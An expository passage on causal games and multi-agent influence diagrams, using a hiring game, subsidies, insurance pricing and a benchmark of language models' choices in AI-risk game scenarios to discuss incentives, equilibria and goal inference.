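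Judgements about fairness can change in the same way. A policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to a protected attribute if changing the attribute would change the decision. With a single decision, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. Suppose temperament is a protected attribute. In the equilibrium with degrees, the firm never sees temperament, but it still rejects a lazy worker whom it would have hired had they been hard-working. In the equilibrium where the firm rejects everybody, temperament makes no difference to its decision.

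A lone agent never loses by observing more, because it can ignore what it sees. Hammond and colleagues point out that when there are several agents, one can lose by observing more if the others know about the new information. For example, suppose Alice can offer Bob a deal whose value depends on a coin toss that neither has seen. If they make the deal, Bob gains 3 and Alice loses 2 on heads, while Bob loses 1 and Alice gains 4 on tails. Each expects to gain 1, so she offers the deal and he accepts.

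If Bob can see the coin, he will accept only on heads. Alice would then lose 1 on average by offering the deal, so if she knows he can see it, she doesn't offer and both get 0. Bob therefore has reason to avoid seeing the coin, or at least to stop Alice from finding out that he can. If he could see it without her knowledge, she would still make the offer and he would get 1.5 on average, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5 to him if it is secret and −1 if Alice knows.

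### Interventions before and after agents choose

Hammond and colleagues' causal games can express this difference. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows represent cause and effect, so it can also be used to predict what happens if someone changes a variable from outside. Setting a variable to a fixed value removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

If agents know about a change to the game when they choose their policies, they choose policies for the changed game, even if the change happens later in play. Otherwise, they carry on with the policies they chose for the original game. The mechanised graph has an extra node for each decision rule, distribution and payoff table. A change that the agents know about in advance is an intervention on one of these extra nodes, and its effects can spread to other agents' decision rules.

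Suppose the government pays 2 to every worker who gets a degree. If the agents have already chosen their policies, the subsidy only adds to the payoffs of workers who were getting degrees anyway.

If the agents know about it beforehand, they behave differently. A hard-working worker now gains 1 from a degree even without a job, so always gets a degree. For a lazy worker, the cost falls from 4 to 2, the cost the mistaken firm assumed in the earlier example. The equilibrium with degrees that this firm imagined is now the only equilibrium. Lazy workers get degrees with probability 2/3, and the firm hires degree-holders with probability 2/3 and rejects everybody else. A hard-working worker gets $\tfrac23 \cdot 3 + 1 = 3$ on average, while a lazy worker and the firm each get 0.

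The table gives the expected payoffs, the worker's first.

| Equilibrium before the subsidy | No subsidy | Subsidy after policies are chosen | Subsidy before policies are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard-working get degrees | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0 |
| Nobody gets a degree | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 0 |

The subsidy can cost the firm everything it was earning, because a degree no longer separates hard-working workers from lazy ones. An analyst who ignored the agents' adaptation would wrongly conclude that the subsidy can't hurt the firm. With a subsidy of 0.5, ignoring adaptation doesn't change the result, because lazy workers still don't find a degree worthwhile.

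### Every equilibrium, some equilibrium or a chosen one

Because a game can have several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal question as a set with one value for each equilibrium. One can then ask what is true of every value or of at least one, or how large or small the values can be. One can also restrict the set with an equilibrium refinement, or assign probabilities to the equilibria.

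Whichever equilibrium came before the announced subsidy, the worker gains, the firm doesn't, and the subsidy costs the government 5/3 on average, which is more than the worker gains. Whether the firm loses anything depends on the earlier equilibrium. If we keep only proper equilibria, in which agents make worse mistakes less often, the earlier equilibrium was the one with degrees, and the firm loses 1.

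When a game has many equilibria, it is easy to miss some of the possible answers to a question about it. In their version of the hiring game, Hammond and colleagues ask what payoff a worker would expect if forced to study after the firm had chosen its policy. They list two values, −3/2 and 7/2, but every value between them is also possible, because in one family of equilibria nobody studies and so the firm may hire graduates with any probability.

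The largest example is a model of the UK home insurance market, where firms charge existing customers more than new ones. Banning this practice is reported to leave customers about £29 worse off on average, with one firm charging £288 and the other £250. These prices aren't an equilibrium of the model, though. Switching costs £38, exactly the difference in price, so customers of the more expensive firm who are willing to switch are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the cheaper firm could charge its own customers £295 and lose none of them. If they leave, the more expensive firm could keep them by charging £287. The £29 figure is therefore little evidence of the ban's effect.

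We can also use causal games to work out what would have happened if an agent had decided differently. Suppose a firm rejects a worker who has no degree, and we ask what would have happened if the worker had got one. In the equilibrium with degrees, a worker without one must be lazy. With a degree, this worker would have got the job, but with a payoff of $3 - 4 = -1$ instead of 0. In the equilibrium where the firm rejects everybody, the worker could have either temperament and would have got a degree but no job, for an average payoff of −2.5.

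If the imagined change would have led the agents to choose different policies, one also has to decide how much to infer about the imagined equilibrium from the real one. Hammond and colleagues' simpler method allows every equilibrium of the changed game, and they also give an algorithm that keeps any decision rules the change wouldn't affect.

### What a diagram can rule out

The tests for a single agent can still rule out incentives in games. If an agent has one decision, fixing everybody else's policies turns the game into a single-agent problem on the same graph. An incentive that the graph rules out is therefore absent in every equilibrium. For example, no directed path leads from the firm's decision to the worker's degree, so the firm never has a reason to use its hiring decision to influence who gets a degree.

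The firm may still have reason to influence degrees through its policy. Suppose nobody is getting a degree. If the firm could publicly commit to hiring all degree-holders and nobody else, hard-working people would start getting degrees and the firm's payoff would rise from 0 to 1. The mechanised graph shows this as an arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's. An AI system whose developer publishes its decision rule could be in the same position as the firm. An incentive analysis therefore has to specify whether the agent is choosing an action or a policy that others will see.

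Where an arrow or path is present, the analyst usually has to solve the game to find out whether the incentive exists. The difficulty depends on the size of the blocks. Hammond and colleagues timed a game in which pairs of agents play matching pennies and one more agent wins only if everybody chooses heads. With nine agents, solving each pair separately was about a thousand times faster than solving the whole tree. If every agent's payoff had depended on everybody else's choice, there would have been only one block and no such speedup.

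When a block is too large to solve, its equilibria are also doubtful as forecasts of what the agents will do. If no known method can find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, there is little reason to think the agents have found one, unless learning leads them there.

Several AI agents may be copies of one model, and the analyst has to choose whether the diagram represents them as separate agents or as one. Suppose two copies each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the copies are separate agents, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they are one agent that uses the same decision rule twice and cares about the total, the best rule is always to cooperate, which earns 6. This single agent is absent-minded in the formal sense, so the usual guarantee of an equilibrium may not apply once other agents are involved.

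These problems have partial remedies. A model with two or three decisions can show how an incentive arises even if it leaves out most of a real system, and we can often find all its equilibria by hand, as in the hiring game. If a claim holds in every equilibrium, we don't need to predict which one the agents will reach.

One can also assume less about the agents. Hammond and colleagues attach a "rationality relation" to each decision, which lists the rules an agent might choose given everything relevant to that decision. The list can include rules that are only close to optimal, which makes the assumption more realistic but the conclusions weaker. If the firm accepts any payoff within 0.5 of its best, it might hire everybody while nobody gets a degree. The payoffs are then 3 for the worker and −0.5 for the firm, far from those of any exact equilibrium.

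Learning a solution avoids having to solve a block exactly, but the guarantees for learning don't determine which outcome a particular group of agents will reach.

### Do language models play equilibria?

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave in simple games about AI risks. They began with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved strategic interaction and matched each to one or more of six standard games with two players and two actions. It then wrote a story for each match and filtered the results, which left 1,535 stories. Two people who classified 30 of the stories agreed on 26 of them.

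In one scenario, the defence ministers of two rival states must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. A model reads the story from one side and recommends an action, then does the same for the other side. The story describes the consequences in words, without numerical payoffs.

The study covered 15 models, the newest from December 2025. The table shows how often a model's two recommendations together gave the highest total payoff, and how often they formed a Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies.

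| Game | The players' situation | Highest total payoff | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting always pays more, but both lose if both defect | 47% | 32% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to yield, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 13% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but they prefer different options | 47% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating pays best, but only if both do it | 57% | 76% |
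| Coordination | Both must pick the same one of two equally good options | 80% | 80% |
| No Conflict | One option is best for both | 100% | 100% |

Overall, the models reached the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated on both sides 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time.

The low Nash score in Chicken could be misleading, because the measure ignores equilibria in which the players randomise. In such an equilibrium, the two drivers at the crossing reach the outcome where exactly one gives way only 4/9 of the time. But these models mostly did not randomise. When Cobben and colleagues repeated a sample of the scenarios with 13 of the models, about 92% of the answers matched that model's most common answer to the scenario.

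The models seem to have been able to find the equilibria even when they didn't play them. When Cobben and colleagues presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as payoffs alone, without the stories, the average Nash score rose from 32% to 91%, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from almost always cooperating to always defecting. A diagram with those payoffs would have predicted the behaviour well in the bare game and badly in the story version, although the two are supposed to be the same game.

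Details that a diagram leaves out also affected which equilibrium the models reached. In Coordination, many models picked the option listed first. In a version of the scenarios that also gave the payoffs, randomizing the order of the options lowered their success by 10.5 percentage points on average. Pairing different models lowered the share of scenarios that reached the highest total payoff from 63% to 57% among answers that could be scored, mostly because cooperative models were paired with uncooperative ones. Pairing different models helped in Battle of the Sexes, where two copies of the same model often chose opposite options.

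### Messages, contracts and mediators

Cobben and colleagues also added a sentence or two to the scenarios describing an institution that might help. In causal games, these additions are interventions that the agents learn about before choosing. Across six models, the highest total payoff became more common with all five institutions: messages between the players, binding contracts, penalties for breaking a contract, side payments and a mediator who recommends actions. From a baseline of 62%, contracts raised the rate least, by 3 percentage points, and the mediator raised it most, by 31.

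The mediator's success isn't evidence of correlated equilibrium. Even if the models handled every other scenario perfectly, they could have reached 93% only by cooperating in at least three-quarters of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. They were following the mediator's advice even though defecting always gives a higher payoff under the stated payoffs, so that advice can't be part of a correlated equilibrium.

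In Chicken, by contrast, messages raised the share of games ending in disaster from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Each side was told that the other would yield, and many models then recommended not yielding. Each recommendation was a best reply to what the model had been told, but the two sides had been told incompatible things.

The models in this study advised someone else and played each game only once, with no private information. *CoopEval* (2026), by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, studies repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts, but in four social dilemmas with abstract payoffs. Neither benchmark tests whether models reach equilibrium in a game with several blocks, or in one like the hiring game, where an agent has to infer something from another agent's action.

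### Whose payoffs?

A model that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma story may be failing to maximise its payoff, or it may be pursuing something the payoffs omit, such as avoiding harm to third parties. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measurement can settle such questions objectively. In their view, evidence that a system pursues a goal shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

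They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it by assuming that it optimises for that goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze keeps moving towards some cheese. One can predict this equally well by assuming that the mouse wants that piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. These goals would lead to different behaviour in other mazes, but one can always divide a goal more finely than the evidence so far can distinguish.

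A mouse's goal is harder to infer when there is a second mouse. If one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese, the rival may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, the first mouse needs to know the rival's decision rule, and anyone trying to infer the first mouse's goal needs to know what that mouse assumes about its rival. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model. That conclusion is too strong for a game between two mice with a few moves each, which is small enough to solve.

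The objection doesn't depend on computing power, though. A firm that rejects every applicant may have the payoffs of the hiring game and be in the equilibrium in which no one gets a degree, or it may dislike hiring. It behaves the same way in both cases but could respond quite differently to a subsidy.

This limits what an incentive analysis can claim about a trained AI system, because its developers choose the rewards used in training but can't be sure what goals the system has learned. The analysis can still show what would follow if the agents had certain goals. Results that use only the graph assume which variables each agent cares about, but not how much. Even this weaker assumption can greatly affect the conclusions. For example, if the firm cares about degrees instead of temperament, its decision no longer relies on the worker's.

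### Building large models from small ones

Real systems contain too many agents, databases and programs to draw as one small diagram. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* proposes building models of these systems from parts. A part may have inputs with no probability distribution of their own, and another part can supply those inputs. The actions available at a decision can also depend on earlier variables, so a model can prevent an agent from spending money it doesn't have.

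One example is a consumer with savings $b_1$ and income $y_1$ who decides how much to spend, $c_1$, and earns a gross return $R$ on the rest. Next period, with income $y_2$, the consumer spends everything that remains. The consumer's savings link the two periods, so one can solve the second for every possible amount and use the result in the first:

$$\max_{c_1}\; u(c_1) + \beta\, u\big(R(b_1 + y_1 - c_1) + y_2\big).$$

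Here $u$ is the utility of spending and $\beta$ is the weight on the future. This replaces a joint choice of two amounts with two simpler choices made one after the other, much as the block-by-block procedure does.

A process repeats such a model over time. It can include how an agent forms and stores memories, and the resources this takes, instead of assuming that the agent always has a perfect reasoner's beliefs. This could make it better suited than a standard MAID to agents with limited memory or computing power.

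The framework so far covers only one agent at a time, though an extension to several is planned. Composing parts will be harder with several agents, because parts that are easy to solve separately may depend on each other once joined. In the hiring game, the firm's part takes as input the share of degree-holders who are hard-working, and the worker's part takes the firm's hiring probabilities. Each part can be solved in one line on its own. When they are joined, each part's output becomes the other's input, and finding values that satisfy both parts means finding an equilibrium.
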